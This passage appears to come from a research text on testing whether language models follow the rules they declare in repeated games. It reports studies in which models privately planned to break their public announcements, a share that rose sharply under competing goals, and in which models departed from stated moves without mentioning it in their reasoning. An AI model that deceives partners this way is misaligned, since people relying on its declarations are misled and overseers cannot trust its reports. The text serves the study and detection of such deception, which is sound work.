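A model may also depart from the rule it declared because it never planned to follow that rule. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Agents Lie* by separately recording a model's private plan, public announcement and action. Five copies of the same model played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each copy first stated privately what it planned to do and what it would announce. The copies then announced their moves in turn, and each chose its action after seeing all the announcements.

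The table shows how often each model broke the rule it announced. The figure in brackets, calculated from the paper's breakdown of the results, is the share of those breaks that the model's private plan had already described.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners share a bill equally | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| A bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
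| Fishermen share a lake that can collapse | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Someone must volunteer or all lose | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Players contribute to a shared fund | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Overall, the models broke about 49 per cent of their announcements, and in about 79 per cent of those cases the model had described the break in its private plan. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in one game but broke most of its announcements in another. Testing a declared rule in one game is therefore weak evidence of the model's honesty in others.

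The private plan helps to show whether a model planned to depart from its announcement or switched later. When GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement in the volunteering game, it had nearly always planned to follow it, which suggests that it was responding to the other players' announcements. In the bill-sharing game, it had planned almost every departure. An experimenter could likewise ask for a private plan before the model declares its rule to a partner.

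These plans are still the model's own reports, and the procedure may have encouraged deception. The planning prompt asked separately what the model would do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two could differ. The model also saw its private plan again when it chose its action. In a follow-up in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed copies of GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Of the rounds that the researchers classed as premeditated or impulsive, about 19 per cent were premeditated when the copies had the same goals, and about 80 per cent were when they had competing goals. Planned deception therefore occurs without those prompts, but how common it is depends heavily on the setting.

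An announcement also covers only one move, in a situation the model is already in, while a declared rule covers every history, including those with betrayals that have not happened. A model that has declared the two-in-total trigger could keep its announcement but break its rule by announcing cooperation after a second betrayal and then cooperating. A model could also break its announcement by following a rule that responds to what the other players announce. The rates in the table therefore do not estimate how often declared rules are false.

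### Changing one's mind after a betrayal

One objection to the whole method is that a model that cooperates after a second betrayal may have reasonably changed its mind, in which case its cooperation is not evidence that it declared its strategy falsely. People often say they will end a relationship if something happens again, then find good reasons not to. A model can have good reasons too. In the game with δ = 3/4, four rounds remain on average at the start of each round. If both players defect from then on, each can expect 4 points, compared with 12 if they return to cooperation. The threat in the two-in-total trigger may therefore be worth making even if the model would lose too many points by carrying it out.

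The objection is right about sincerity, since a model can honestly expect to retaliate and then decide against it. But the declaration was a claim about exactly this situation, so if the model forgives a second betrayal, the declaration was wrong. A partner who relied on it would have been misled, whether or not the model was sincere.

An experimenter can also test whether the model reconsidered its rule by asking it to declare its rule again after the test history. The test uses three sets of copies of the model, all starting from the original declaration. The first set is shown D C D and moves. The second is shown D C D and declares its rule again before moving. The third is shown C C C and declares its rule again, which shows how often the declaration changes when nobody has defected.

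Suppose the copies asked only for a move mostly cooperate after D C D. If the copies asked to declare again after D C D mostly choose a more forgiving rule, while those asked after C C C keep the original, the betrayals probably changed the declaration. If the copies still declare the two-in-total trigger after D C D, a revised rule is unlikely to explain the cooperation. If the declaration changes even after C C C, the model may have no settled rule.

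The request has to come before the move, because a model that has already cooperated may revise its declaration to match. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in the bill-sharing game in *When Agents Lie*. It broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second. The payoffs show that it ordered the expensive dish almost every time in both rounds, so it had changed its announcements rather than its play. The experimenter should therefore test a revised declaration on a new history. If the model now declares that it will defect after three betrayals, the next history should be D C D C D.

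Declaring again can change how a model plays. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small models switched moves between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time on average without a message, but 18.9 per cent when a one-sentence message preceded play. The experimenter should compare the moves of copies that declared again with those of copies that did not.

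Searching a model's reasoning for signs of a changed mind can't reliably show whether it changed its mind. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had announced a particular move in a one-shot game, and the models chose a different move in 56.6 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures on a five-point scale, whose middle level included phrases such as "changing mind" and "reconsidering". For most models, most departures scored below that level. The models had not chosen the announcements, so they may have had little reason to discuss them, but the result shows that a model can depart from a stated move without mentioning the departure.

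If nearly every copy of the model departs from its declared rule after D C D, the departure is predictable, and the experimenter can describe the model's actual rule as one that forgives two separate betrayals. This check is rarely possible with people, because nobody can return them to the moment before the betrayal to see whether they would change their minds again.

### Working through one pattern of results

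Suppose an experimenter runs all the controls on a model that has declared the two-in-total trigger, with fifty copies in each condition, and gets these results:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test after D | 48 of 50 cooperate |
| Ordinary test after D C D | 6 of 50 defect |
| Rule applied for a third party after D C D | 49 of 50 answer "defect" |
| Number of defections stated after D C D | 8 of 50 defect |
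| Rule assigned as an instruction after D C D | 47 of 50 defect |
| Program written after the declaration, run on D C D | 49 of 50 programs defect |
| Questions after the move | 48 of 50 report two defections, and 2 doubt the record |
| New declaration after D C D, before moving | 45 of 50 repeat the two-in-total trigger |

The model cooperated after one defection (D), as the trigger prescribes, but seldom defected after a second (D C D). It can apply the rule, because it did so for a third party and when instructed to. It does not seem to have lost count, since it reported the defections correctly and stating the number of defections made almost no difference. The programs show that the experimenter read the declaration correctly. Few copies of the model doubted the record, and few changed their declaration after seeing the betrayals.

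The most likely remaining explanation is that the declaration does not describe how the model plays. The model may have been mistaken about its own play, or it may have declared a rule it did not intend to follow. A private plan could help distinguish the two. If most copies privately planned to forgive every betrayal before they declared the trigger, they did not intend to follow it.

The experimenter can then look for the rule the model does follow. A model that cooperates after both D and D C D could be following ALLC, TF2T or the two-in-a-row trigger. The history D D separates ALLC from the other two, and D D C separates TF2T from the two-in-a-row trigger.

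A different result in one row of the table could change the diagnosis. If 45 copies had defected when a line told them the number of defections, and the same kind of line had not increased defection after D, the model would probably have been losing count. If 49 of the programs had cooperated after D C D, the experimenter would have to re-examine what the model meant by "twice" in its declaration.
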